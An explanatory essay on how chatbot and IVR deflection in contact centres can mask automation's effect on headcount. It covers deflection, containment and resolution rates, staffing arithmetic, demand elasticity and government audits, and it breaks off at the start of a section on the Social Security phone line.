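# How deflected tasks can hide automation's progress in employment statistics

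## What a deflected task is and what employment statistics count

A deflected task is a piece of work that a machine finishes before it reaches a worker. The term comes from customer service, where companies have spent decades steering customers towards automated phone menus, then websites and apps, and lately AI systems, so that fewer of them need to speak to an employee. In more familiar forms of automation, a machine takes over work that a particular person was already doing. When a chatbot answers a question, nobody loses a job at that moment, because the question never reached an employee.

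People who judge automation's progress by counting jobs may therefore overlook deflection, especially in an industry whose customers keep asking for more help. Machines could do more of the work every year while the number of employees also grows. Customer service and banking are good places to check for this, because firms in both handed simple requests to machines long before the current generation of AI.

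### From the phone menu to the agent

Take a customer who wants to know the balance on her credit card. Her request is a contact, meaning one customer request by phone, chat, email or app, and the operation that answers it is a contact centre. ("Call centre" is the older name, and still the usual one for phone work.)

If she phones, she will probably reach interactive voice response (IVR), the automated menus and voice systems that answer or route calls. She keys in her card number, a recorded voice reads out the balance, and she hangs up. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005), Brown, Gans and colleagues analysed all the calls from 1999 at an Israeli bank's small call centre. Of more than 1.2 million calls, about 750,000 ended in the IVR. The other 450,000 callers asked for an agent, a human worker who answers contacts, and about a fifth of them gave up before one was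 free. At most 13 regular agents, five agents for internet customers and a supervisor were on duty at any time. Nobody could have worked out from those staff numbers that the IVR was finishing about three in five calls.

Managers describe a call that ends this way as contained. The containment rate is the share of contacts entering an automated system that end there without transfer to an agent. *Containment vs deflection vs resolution*, a guide from the support software vendor My AskAI, traces the measure to interactive voice response (IVR) phone systems, a couple of decades before chatbots.

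Our customer may instead open the bank's app and type her question to a bot. Simple bots offer a fixed menu, with options such as checking a balance, the example given by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) reports that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots. Capital One's could also pay a bill, lock a card and list recent transactions. A manager who believes that the customer would otherwise have spoken to an agent will count her as deflected. The deflection rate is the share of contacts that a company says it kept from reaching an agent. *Call deflection*, by TELUS Digital, a firm that answers customers on behalf of other companies, gives balance requests handled by IVR as a standard case. *Deflection rate*, by Decagon, which sells AI support software, describes the rate as a proxy for how much support work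 has moved to automation. The proxy is shaky because the company has to guess what the customer would have done without the bot.

Suppose the balance is higher than she expected because of a charge she does not recognise. The menu can only read out the same figure again, so she needs an agent, who opens the account, asks about the charge, starts a dispute and writes up the notes. Average handle time is the mean time agents spend on one contact, including paperwork, and agent-hours are the total time they spend on contacts. If the bot fails to recognise the dispute and she gives up, her contact still ends inside the automated system and may be counted as contained. The CFPB published complaints from people in that position, including a cardholder who expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept sending them "in circles". Companies therefore need a separate resolution rate, the share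 of contacts in which they solved the customer's problem.

### Automating a task and eliminating a job

Answering balance queries is one of many tasks that customer service representatives do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the others in *Customer Service Representatives*: taking orders, processing payments, changing accounts, handling returns and complaints, recording what happened, and passing hard cases to a supervisor. A bot that takes over every balance query fully automates that task but doesn't eliminate the job.

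*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formula for how automating tasks translates into automating whole jobs. Let β be the share of all tasks that machines can do, and let τ be the number of core tasks in a job, all of which machines must be able to do before the job is fully automated. If core tasks are spread independently across the range of tasks, the chance that a given job is fully automated is β^τ. When machines can do 80% of tasks, that chance is 33% for a job with five core tasks and 11% for a job with ten. In this model, job losses trail task automation for a long time, then catch up quickly as β approaches 1.

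Contact centres fit the formula badly. Many agents do much the same work, so an employer can run a smaller team without fully automating any one agent's job. The reduction depends on how many agent-hours the bot removes, and so on which contacts it takes. *AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving*, a 2026 article from ICMI, a trade publisher for contact centres, gives the example of a team with 100,000 calls a month, averaging six minutes each, of which AI deflects 60%. The article describes easy calls as lasting three minutes. If all 60,000 deflected calls were that short, they took up 180,000 of the team's 600,000 minutes. The bot has then removed 60% of the calls but only 30% of the work, and the remaining 40,000 calls average ten and a half minutes. A team of 100 agents would shrink to about 70, not 40. These numbers are illustrative, and ICMI offers no data for its statement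 that handle times are rising wherever AI succeeds. But the same arithmetic applies whenever automation takes the shortest and simplest contacts first.

The employer decides whether the other 30 agents leave. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews inside organisations, distinguishes the hours that a fixed amount of work requires from the number of people on the payroll, because a firm can take on more projects or move the freed staff elsewhere. The job itself may also change. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), AI can take a single task out of a bundle of weakly connected tasks and narrow the human job that remains, whereas tasks that depend closely on one another tend to stay together. Reading out a balance was easy to split off because it has little to do with settling a dispute.

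*AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), names three things that decide whether a technology creates or destroys jobs beyond a single firm: how much of the work it automates, how much extra customer demand its productivity gains bring, and whether new tasks emerge for people. Deflection directly concerns only the first. Headcount, the number of people employed regardless of what they do or how busy they are, reflects all three.

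### Three ways of counting the same workers

Headcount itself comes in several versions, and the one in a news story is often not the one a reader imagines.

Statisticians can count people by occupation, meaning the work they do, whatever industry they work in. The main U.S. source is a survey of employers, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes in *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*. It covers full-time and part-time jobs at U.S. workplaces and excludes the self-employed. For May 2023, the bureau estimated that there were about 2.86 million customer service representatives, working in shops, insurers, banks and almost every other industry.

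The official definition of a customer service representative centres on the work that bots take first. It describes someone who gives "basic or scripted information in response to routine inquiries" and may also handle general complaints. People who mainly sell, repair or give technical support belong to other occupations. The survey's rules also place an employee who does the work of two occupations in the one that demands more skill. An agent who now spends the day on technical faults because a bot handles all her balance queries could therefore drop out of the occupation while keeping her job. The count would then overstate job losses, the opposite of the error that deflection should cause.

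Industry statistics count everyone who works at a certain kind of business. The US definition of telephone call centres, reproduced in World of Taxonomy's *56142 Telephone Call Centers*, covers establishments that answer or make contacts for clients or for other establishments of the same enterprise. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Telephone call centres* covers establishments that mainly receive or make telephone calls "for others". Under both definitions, agents who sit in a bank's ordinary offices count as bank employees. The wider US group that includes call centres, business support services, employed only 269,120 of the 2.86 million customer service representatives in 2023, about 9%. These representatives made up 36% of the group's staff, so nearly two-thirds of the people in the industry figure did some other job. Call centre employment could therefore collapse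 while most customer service representatives were unaffected, and an industry figure can hold steady while managers and technicians replace agents.

The third count is the employer's own, which companies announce when it suits them. When Salesforce, a software company, cut 4,000 customer service roles in 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he needed "less heads", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Such announcements are quick and specific, but they cover only the people on the company's payroll, not the staff of any outsourcer it also pays.

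The table takes one American bank and shows where the people who serve its customers turn up.

| Worker | US occupation count | US call centre industry | Bank's own headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the bank's ordinary US offices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent at a separate US site that the bank runs as a contact centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent at a US outsourcer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payroll clerk at a US outsourcer | No | Yes | No |
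| Agent at the bank's own site in Manila | No | No | Yes, if the bank reports staff worldwide |
| Agent at an outsourcer in Manila | No | No | No |

The agent in the last row answers American customers' questions about American cards, but she appears in none of the three columns. The bank does not count her because the outsourcer employs her, and the US survey does not cover her workplace because it is in the Philippines. The Philippine industry's own tally does include her. Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* (2026) reports that this tally put contact centre and business process employment at 1.68 million people in 2025 (BPO stands for business process outsourcing).

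This gap can make automation's effect on jobs look larger or smaller than it is. If the bank closes its Ohio phone site and hires the Manila outsourcer, US employment falls, and an observer with only US figures may wrongly attribute the loss to automation. If the bank later gives the same calls to a bot and ends the contract, automation has replaced people who served American customers, but US employment figures don't change.

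The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of survey data for each set of occupational estimates, and warns that sudden changes in staffing therefore show up only gradually. For example, five of the six rounds of data in its May 2020 estimates dated from before the pandemic. Even if firms sharply cut the number of agents at once, the estimates would take time to show the full drop.

### Three claims and a rival reading

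The idea that deflection hides automation combines three claims, and any of them could be wrong while the others hold.

The least demanding claim is that machines absorb work while headcount grows. To support it, a researcher needs data showing that the number of contacts machines complete and the number of agents both rose over the same period in the same place. The Israeli bank's records are not enough because they show a machine doing most of the answering in a single year, but not whether either number was rising.

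The claim that headcount lags behind automation is stronger, since it implies that headcount eventually falls and that the earlier spread of machines is one reason. An industry in which bots and human agents both increase for thirty years has shown that the two can grow together, but it has not yet shown a lag.

The claim most useful to a forecaster is that other measures change before headcount does. Agent-hours, average handle time, the share of contacts that still reach a person, or the rate of hiring might change direction while the number of employees is still rising. Such a measure has to turn before headcount falls, and it must not turn when no fall is coming. Average handle time, for example, could rise because bots have taken the short calls or because the company has launched a confusing product.

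A simpler reading is that if demand keeps pace with automation, nothing important is hidden, because the jobs are still there. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues along these lines in Apollo's *Where is the AI jobs shock* (2026). He reasons that job losses from AI should show first in India and the Philippines, where outsourcing employs so many people, and finds that unemployment in both countries is lower than in 2021. His explanation, which Rogelberg quotes, is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. On this account, when each customer contact costs less, companies serve more customers through more channels and so buy more call centre work. The mechanism is standard economics, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also hold that lower prices can raise employment when customers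 respond by buying much more.

Slok's evidence is weaker than the reasoning. A national unemployment rate depends on every industry, including farming and construction, so a contact centre industry could shrink considerably before the rate changed noticeably. Growth in the total can also hide a change in its make-up. Newswav points out that the Philippine sector can keep growing while its entry-level work shrinks.

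A better argument for the rival reading than the unemployment figures is that estimates of hidden automation can be too high. Claiming that steady employment hides automation requires an estimate of implied automated labour, which is the number of agents needed to handle today's contacts by earlier methods minus the number employed. But many of today's contacts exist only because a machine made them free. By October 2022, nearly 32 million customers had used Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, in over a billion interactions, according to the CFPB. That is about thirty each, and it is hard to believe that those customers would otherwise have made a billion phone calls, or that the bank would have hired people to answer them. An estimate that treats every interaction as a displaced call therefore includes workers who would never have been hired.

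The two readings imply the same number of jobs today but differ about the future. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of US customer service representatives to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, as self-service systems that now do simple tasks gradually take on more. If demand for the harder contacts grows fast enough to prevent this decline, past deflection will not have been a sign of job losses to come. If demand slows, or machines learn to handle disputed charges as well as balance inquiries, forecasters could have used the record of deflection to estimate how many jobs depended on continued growth in demand.

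## How headcount can rise while machines take more of the work

To work out how many jobs depend on continued growth in demand, a forecaster needs a rule that connects the number of contacts with the number of agents. Planners in contact centres have one. In its simplest form it is an identity, true by definition as long as every term covers the same month:

agents = contacts × (1 − share automated) × average handle time ÷ productive hours per agent

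Contacts are all customer requests, including those a machine finishes. The share automated is the fraction that never reaches an agent, so the first two terms together give the number of contacts that agents answer. Multiplying by average handle time turns that number into agent-hours. Productive hours are the hours one agent spends on contacts in a month, which are well below the hours the employer pays for. An agent paid for 160 hours a month might lose 15% of them to breaks, training and absence, then spend 12% of the rest waiting for a call, which leaves about 120.

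Real planning is more elaborate. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 research review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, starts from the offered load, the rate at which calls arrive multiplied by the mean time each takes. If 400 hours of work arrive every hour, the centre needs at least 400 agents on the phones. Because calls arrive at random, exactly 400 agents would leave an ever-longer queue, so planners add a margin that grows with the square root of the load, which comes to 34 agents in the review's example. By the same rule a load of 200 needs about 24 extra, so halving the work cuts the staff on duty from 434 to 224, or 48%. Staff numbers in a large centre are therefore nearly proportional to the work. In a centre with ten or fifteen agents, the margin is a larger share of the staff, so staff numbers fall noticeably less than the work does.

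Automation is only one of the things a manager can change. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models a call centre for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and gives several ways to reach the same performance goal. The agency could reach it with no extra staff by cutting handle time by 75%, or by requiring people to renew their eligibility only once a year. With 50 more staff, halving handle time would be enough.

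For small changes, the identity implies that the percentage growth in agents is roughly the growth in contacts, plus the growth in the share that still reaches a person, plus the growth in handle time, minus the growth in productive hours. (With logarithms the sum is exact.) As automation spreads, the share reaching a person shrinks, but if productive hours are unchanged, headcount still rises when contacts and handle time together grow faster than that share falls.

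These terms are linked. Gans and colleagues point out that when customers start serving themselves through IVR, fewer calls reach agents and the average length of the remaining calls changes. A manager who puts a new deflection rate into the identity but keeps the old handle time will miscalculate the number of agents needed, usually setting it too low.

### Why a deflection rate overstates the labour saved

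The size of that error depends on how much contacts vary in length. If every call took six minutes, removing half the calls would remove half the work. In practice, most calls are short and a few are very long. Statisticians often describe such times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of those logarithms, σ, measures how much the times vary. With σ = 1, a call one standard deviation above the typical call on the log scale takes about 2.7 times as long.

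The Israeli bank's call centre gives good evidence for the lognormal shape. Brown and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fit the lengths of its calls in November and December 1999 almost perfectly. A formal test did reject an exact match, but with tens of thousands of calls such a test can detect trivial differences. The clearest difference was a small excess of very short calls. The mean call lasted 201 seconds and the median 124, and in a lognormal distribution that ratio implies a σ of about 0.98. Gualandi and Toscani (2018), in *Call center service times are lognormal. A Fokker–Planck description*, found the same shape in more than 280,000 jobs that an Italian call centre handled in one month. Their estimate implies a σ of about 1.1, although the jobs were back-office work, not phone calls.

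Now suppose a company automates every contact shorter than some length t. Let μ be the mean of the logarithms and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. The share of contacts automated is

d = Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)

To get the share of agent-hours, each contact has to count in proportion to its length. Weighting a lognormal distribution this way shifts the bell curve of logarithms to the right by σ² and leaves its width unchanged. The share of hours in contacts shorter than t is therefore Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ − σ). Substituting the first expression gives

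share of agent-hours removed = Φ(Φ⁻¹(d) − σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The table applies the formula with σ = 1 to a centre whose contacts averaged six minutes before automation.

| Contacts automated, shortest first | Agent-hours removed | Mean handle time of the remaining contacts | Growth in contacts that would keep headcount level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 8.0 minutes | 7% |
| 50% | 16% | 10.1 minutes | 19% |
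| 70% | 32% | 13.7 minutes | 46% |
| 90% | 61% | 23.3 minutes | 157% |

A bot that took contacts at random would remove the same share of hours as of contacts. The gap between the two cases is widest in the middle of the range, where a company could truthfully report that it had automated half its contacts and still have 84% of the work left. In ICMI's invented example, bots deflect 60% of calls and remove 30% of the work, compared with 23% under this formula.

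Strict shortest-first automation is an extreme case, though. In the Israeli data, the IVR already finished most calls, yet half the calls that agents answered still lasted about two minutes or less. If the machine had taken calls strictly in order of length, all the agents' calls would have been longer than some cutoff. Short calls also aren't always simple. Calls from prospective customers were the shortest of the four main types, averaging 115 seconds, and a bank has good reason to want a person to answer them. In the first ten months of the year, 7% of agents' calls lasted under ten seconds, mainly because some agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest.

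A small change to the formula allows for this. Suppose companies automate contacts in order of how easy they are for a machine, and let ρ be the correlation between that order and the logarithm of handle time. The share of hours removed becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(d) − ρσ). With ρ = 1 the machine takes the shortest contacts first, and with ρ = 0 length makes no difference. At ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, automating half the contacts removes 31% of the hours, about twice as much as in the table. A published deflection rate is not enough to estimate ρ, which also requires data on how long agents used to spend on the kinds of contact the bot now handles.

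The labour saved also depends on how much call lengths vary. For the Israeli bank's ordinary service calls, σ was nearer 0.9, and automating the shortest half would have removed 18% of the hours. A centre that handles only one narrow kind of request would have a smaller σ still, and its deflection rate would be a better guide to the labour saved.

### A worked example

A contact centre that answers 1,000,000 contacts a month, all through agents and at an average of six minutes each, uses 100,000 agent-hours. If each agent works 120 productive hours a month, the centre needs 833 agents.

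The company then automates the shortest half of its contacts, while the total grows by 25% with no change in the mix. Agents now answer 625,000 contacts instead of a million, but these average 10.1 minutes, so the centre needs 876 agents, 5% more than before. Without automation, it would have needed 1,042 agents to answer 1,250,000 contacts at six minutes each.

In log points (logarithms multiplied by 100, which are roughly like percentages), growth in contacts adds 22 to headcount, automation subtracts 69, and longer handle times add back 52. A planner who ignored the longer handle times would forecast 521 agents, 355 fewer than the centre needs.

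The difference between 1,042 and 876 is the implied automated labour. As a formula:

implied automated labour = contacts today × (1 − earlier share automated) × earlier handle time ÷ earlier productive hours − agents today

In this example, the difference is 165 agents (1,041.7 minus 876.4, before rounding), or 16% of the labour that the contacts would otherwise have taken. Employment statistics would not include these 165 people, because the company never hired them.

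The result depends on the ordering. With 25% more contacts and half of them automated, headcount grows only if automation removes less than 20% of the hours. For σ = 1, that requires a correlation ρ above about 0.84. At ρ = 0.5 the centre needs 720 agents, 14% fewer than before, and the automation would show in any headcount figure.

The example also assumes that the extra contacts resemble the old ones. Suppose instead that all 250,000 are quick balance checks, which customers make because the app is free and always open, and that the bot handles them all. The deflection rate rises from 50% to 60%. Agents handle the same 500,000 long contacts as they would have without any growth, and the centre needs 701 agents, 16% fewer than at the start. So contact growth protects agents' jobs only when it brings in work that agents do.

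Contacts can also grow for reasons other than customers wanting more help. Koole and Li (2021), in *A practice-oriented overview of call center workforce planning*, saw no sign that the call centre market was shrinking despite chatbots and better websites. They suggested that organisations were moving scattered work into central service desks, such as the human resources department at their own university. An employee who answered staff questions in a departmental office becomes a call centre agent when the desk moves, so call centre headcount rises without any new work. Koole and Li also note that people call again when the first call doesn't solve their problem. A bad bot could therefore create some of the contact growth that seems to offset its effect on jobs.

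Handle time is the least certain term. In the table, each contact has a fixed length, so removing short contacts doesn't change the long ones. But Koole and Li report evidence that agents work faster when the centre is busy. Gualandi and Toscani derive the lognormal shape from agents' behaviour. In their model, agents hurry the next job after overrunning the manager's time limit and take longer over it after finishing early. If handle times come partly from such limits, a manager who doesn't raise the limit after automation could keep the average well below 10.1 minutes and need fewer agents, though customers would probably get somewhat worse service.

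### How a flat headcount can turn down quickly

Automating one more contact saves the agent time that contact would have taken. Under shortest-first automation, the next contact is always longer than the last, so each extra percentage point of automation saves more labour than the one before. In the six-minute centre with σ = 1, once machines handle 30% of contacts, the next one would take an agent about 0.36 times the average before automation. The next contact reaches that average when machines handle 69%. At 90%, it would take 2.2 times the average, and one extra percentage point of automation saves six times as many hours as it did at 30%.

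The table below shows how this affects headcount if nothing else speeds up or slows down. Contacts start at a million a month and grow by 8% a year, and machines take over another tenth of contacts each year.

| Year | Share automated | Agents employed | Agents needed without automation | Implied automated labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 833 | 833 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 890 | 900 | 10 |
| 2 | 20% | 940 | 972 | 32 |
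| 3 | 30% | 983 | 1,050 | 67 |
| 4 | 40% | 1,015 | 1,134 | 119 |
| 5 | 50% | 1,030 | 1,224 | 194 |
| 6 | 60% | 1,021 | 1,322 | 301 |
| 7 | 70% | 975 | 1,428 | 453 |
| 8 | 80% | 868 | 1,542 | 674 |
| 9 | 90% | 648 | 1,666 | 1,018 |

Implied automated labour rises every year, but headcount also rises for the first five, so someone looking only at the headcount column in year 5 would see a growing employer. Headcount growth does slow from the start, from 7% in the first year to under 2% in the fifth, but slower growth has many possible causes besides automation. Headcount then falls by 1%, 5%, 11% and 25% in successive years, with no slump in demand and no breakthrough in technology.

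The weak point of this scenario is its assumption that automation advances at a steady pace. The remaining contacts may be increasingly hard to automate, since longer ones tend to involve disputes, faults and upset customers. If so, the share automated would level off, perhaps at 50% or 60%, and growing demand would keep adding jobs. If the share stayed at 50% while contacts grew by 8% a year, headcount would also grow by 8% a year.

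The change could equally come in jumps. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lowest cost after allowing for risk. The AI's cost includes a share of the fixed cost of training it, which falls as the organisation uses it more, and a penalty for errors, regulatory trouble and damage to reputation. In the simplest version, the organisation assigns each task wholly to the cheapest option, so nothing changes as the AI gradually gets cheaper until the entire task moves at once. A bank that followed this logic with card disputes would go from using human agents for almost all of them to using them for almost none, and a year's worth of change in the table could happen in a quarter. The paper treats a minimum share of human work, such as that set by a rule requiring review,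 as one thing that would prevent a complete switch.

Employers can also cut headcount quickly without dismissing anyone. Gans and colleagues report that staff turnover in many call centres exceeds 50% a year. If a centre with 50% turnover stopped hiring, about two-fifths of its agents would be gone within a year, a steeper fall than any in the table.

### Growth despite automation and growth because of it

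The worked example doesn't explain the 25% growth in contacts, and the headcount is 876 whatever the cause. The growth may have come from a larger population or a new product, in which case the centre employs more people despite automation. Or customers may have made more contacts because automation made service cheap, in which case automation is responsible for some of the jobs.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen models when growth of the second kind is large enough to raise employment, using an industry that makes cloth. Output equals the number of workers multiplied by their productivity. If competition forces firms to pass on their savings, the price of cloth is the wage divided by productivity, so a 1% rise in productivity cuts the price by 1%. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Each unit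 now needs 1% less labour and customers buy ε% more units, so employment changes by (ε − 1)%. Automation adds jobs in the industry if ε is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1.

For the contact centre, the model treats the labour cost per contact as the price. Automating the shortest half of contacts cuts this cost by 16%. The next table shows how much of the same outcome, 876 agents and 25% more contacts, would be due to automation and how much to other causes at different elasticities.

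| Elasticity of demand | Growth in contacts that automation caused | Agents if the company had never automated | Effect of automation on agents' jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,042 | −165 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 955 | −79 |
| 1 | 19% | 876 | 0 |
| 1.29 | 25% | 833 | +43 |

Implied automated labour is 165 in every row, so it measures the work that machines have taken over but can't by itself show how many jobs automation eliminated. Estimating that number also requires the elasticity, which a researcher can't work out from a single company's headcount and contact volumes. The researcher would have to compare similar companies that automated at different times, or find some other change in the cost of service that was unrelated to demand.

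Economists call the case where ε exceeds 1 a Jevons effect, as with the steam engines and coal in the previous section. People who already use a product may use more of it, and people or firms that could not afford it may start. In customer service, for example, a small retailer that had never offered phone support might now be able to.

The cloth industry is Bessen's best example of this effect. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so if American mills supplied most of that cloth, the labour needed to make it more than tripled. Bessen's *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job* reports that machines took over 98% of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. The essay gives the spread of cash machines as a more recent example.

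But the growth stopped, and the number of production workers making broadwoven textiles in the United States fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to only 16,000 in 2011. Employment in this kind of industry follows an upside-down U. In *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, Bessen attributes the turn to satisfied demand. In the early nineteenth century, a typical adult owned one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth when it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most wardrobes were full, and further price cuts led people to buy only a little more cloth, for things like curtains.

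Bessen models this by ranking all the possible uses of cloth by their value to the buyer. People buy cloth for every use worth more than its price. When cloth is expensive, they buy it only for the few most valuable uses, and a small price cut adds many more. Once it is cheap, few uses are left to add. For several common distributions of value, including the normal and the lognormal, the elasticity of demand is greater than 1 above a certain price and less than 1 below it. As continued automation lowers the price past that point, the industry therefore first gains jobs and later loses them.

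This model doesn't quite fit contact centres. Customers rarely pay for a call, so a lower labour cost doesn't give them a lower price. The company gets the saving, and may offer more service or keep the money. Customers do spend time on calls, however, and a bot that answers at midnight without a queue saves them a lot of it, even if the company saves little. Demand might therefore respond to automation more strongly than the 16% saving suggests. But the extra contacts would probably be the ones that are easiest to make through a bot, which add nothing to agents' hours.

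The model also covers technology that makes each worker more productive. Bessen distinguishes this from automation that completely replaces human labour, which always reduces employment in the affected job, and argues that complete replacement is rare. Of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he counts only one that automation has eliminated, the elevator operator. Deflection falls between the two cases, because the bot handles some contacts entirely and leaves the rest to agents. Total contacts served per agent rise, though no individual agent works any faster.

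Bessen's estimates suggest that partial automation has often been accompanied by job growth, at least until 2016. He compared US occupations by how many of their workers used computers, and found that computer use was associated with 1.7% faster employment growth a year in the occupation. Much of this growth came at the expense of other occupations in the same industry, as when graphic designers with computers replaced typesetters. After accounting for those losses, the gain was 0.45% a year. Bessen cautions that the association may not be causal, since some other factor could have made computer-using occupations grow.

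### New tasks and the value of what agents still do

Elasticity covers only how much more of the same service people buy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have names for the three influences on jobs that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues listed. Displacement refers to the work that machines take over, the productivity effect to the labour that extra demand brings, and reinstatement to the new tasks in which people have an advantage. Banerjee and colleagues, reviewing this work, stress that these forces can pull in opposite directions, so an observer can't predict what will happen to employment from a machine's productivity alone.

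In the worked example, the displacement effect is the 165 agents, and the productivity effect is whatever part of the 25% growth came from cheaper service. The example has no reinstatement, since the agents handle the same kinds of contact as before. In a real centre, new work might include correcting the bot's mistakes or advising customers on products the firm couldn't have supported before. How much new work appears depends on choice as well as technology. In *The Wrong Kind of AI*, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that recent innovation has concentrated on automating tasks and done too little to create new ones, and they blame this for stagnating demand for labour.

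Acemoglu and Restrepo also worry about "so-so technologies", which replace workers but barely lower costs. A bot would be one if its licence fees, maintenance and errors cost nearly as much as an agent's wage. It would remove the work of all 165 agents and give the company almost no savings to spend on more service. Bessen disagrees that the speed of productivity growth decides whether jobs rise or fall, because productivity in US textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling. The two positions are largely compatible, because a so-so bot barely lowers prices, which gives demand little to respond to, and even a large price cut helps workers only if demand is elastic.

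*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI strongly replaced labour in individual tasks but had only modest effects on total employment. Firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more, which offset lower demand in the exposed occupations. A company could therefore cut contact-centre agents while expanding its sales or engineering teams, and its total headcount, like industry totals, would hide the loss of agents' jobs.

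All of this treats agents as interchangeable, but the job changes when the easy contacts disappear. David Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), argue that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the inexpert tasks, fewer people are qualified for the remaining work, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and pay falls. They found both patterns in US occupations over four decades.

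Easiest-first deflection clearly removes inexpert tasks. If someone who could read out balances after two days' training can't settle a disputed charge, the company can't reach the 876 agents in the worked example by keeping its original 833 and recruiting 43 more, and it may struggle to find enough qualified agents at the old wage. It would then have a reason to automate more or let customers wait longer, and headcount would be lower than the identity gives. AI systems that suggest answers to agents during a call may have the opposite effect, because a newcomer can use them to handle a fault that once needed an experienced colleague. A contact centre can install both, and the combined effect on its agents' pay and numbers then depends on whether the software removes more expert or inexpert tasks.

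## What deflection and containment rates measure

To use the staffing identity, a forecaster needs to know how many contacts machines handle in place of agents and how long agents would have spent on them. Companies and public agencies seldom publish either number. Instead, they publish a deflection, containment or resolution rate, and these three rates can differ widely for the same customers.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Who reports it |
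|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Contacts that the company believes would otherwise have reached an agent | Usually all contacts | Companies and software vendors |
| Containment | Contacts that end in the automated system without a transfer | Contacts that enter the system | Whoever runs the system, from its logs |
| Resolution | Contacts that solved the customer's problem | Contacts that someone assessed, often only those whose customers answered a survey | Companies, from surveys or reviews of conversations, and occasionally auditors |

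Suppose 1,000 customers open a bank's chatbot. It transfers 300 of them to agents. Another 450 get what they need from the bot, 150 give up, and 100 leave and phone an agent the next day. The containment rate is 70%, because 700 conversations ended without a transfer, and the resolution rate is 45%.

Suppose that 250 of the satisfied customers and 100 of those who gave up would otherwise have contacted an agent. The bot then kept 350 people from contacting an agent, so the true deflection rate is 35%. A company that assumes every contained customer would have contacted an agent will publish 70%. The 100 who gave up also saved the bank labour, so a deflection rate can rise because the service got worse.

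### Where the counts go wrong

Sometimes a deflected contact is one that an organisation turned away. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, counts a call as deflected when it plays the caller a message about its digital services. HMRC ends the call after some of these messages and lets the caller stay on the line after others. The UK's National Audit Office reported in *Customer service* (2024) that deflected calls rose from 9.5 million in 2022–23 to about 12.3 million, a third of all calls, in 2023–24. HMRC did not know how many of these callers then solved their problem online. Only 28% of callers who heard a message were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to an adviser.

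People who hang up complicate every rate, because the organisation has to decide whether to count them in the numerator, the denominator or neither. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) is an audit of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). It examined the chats that taxpayers can have with an IRS employee after using a chatbot. Employees close each chat with a code, and they use the same one, "resolved or deflected", whether the taxpayer was satisfied or was sent to another part of the IRS.

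In 2023 and 2024, 46% of about 636,000 chats ended with that code. The IRS leaves out the 137,000 chats that taxpayers abandoned before an employee joined, which raises the share to 58%. Both percentages are approximate because employees gave some chats several codes and others none, and the records held 22,628 more codes than chats.

Repeat contacts are harder to catch because they may come days later or by another channel. HMRC has tried to catch them with a "digital containment" measure, which checks whether people who use its online services phone within seven days. In 2023, 97% of app users and 94% of online personal tax account users did not phone. But HMRC checked only five main helplines out of its 312 phone lines, and did not know whether people wrote a letter instead. In its 2022 survey of individuals who had used both the phone and online services, 69% said they had phoned because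 they couldn't resolve their issue online.

Most visits to HMRC's app, like most uses of Bank of America's chatbot, would not otherwise have been phone calls. In 2022–23, people opened HMRC's app and online tax accounts 199 million times, up from 62 million in 2016–17, and called HMRC 38 million times. As app use grows, HMRC can report more contained customers even if calls to its advisers stay the same.

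Only a comparison with similar customers who had no bot can show how many contacts the bot prevented. IRS officials wrote in an internal document that automated chatbots had reduced demand for the agency's phone lines. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had never analysed how its chat tools affected phone demand and couldn't substantiate the claim. A fall in calls to a tax agency could just as well come from a change in the law, or from people giving up on a busy line.

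### Automation on the Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, moved its national phone line to a new system in August 2024. The system offers more automated services, including a conversational bot that answers 74 common questions. At a senator's request, the SSA Office of the Inspector General reviewed the line's figures for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

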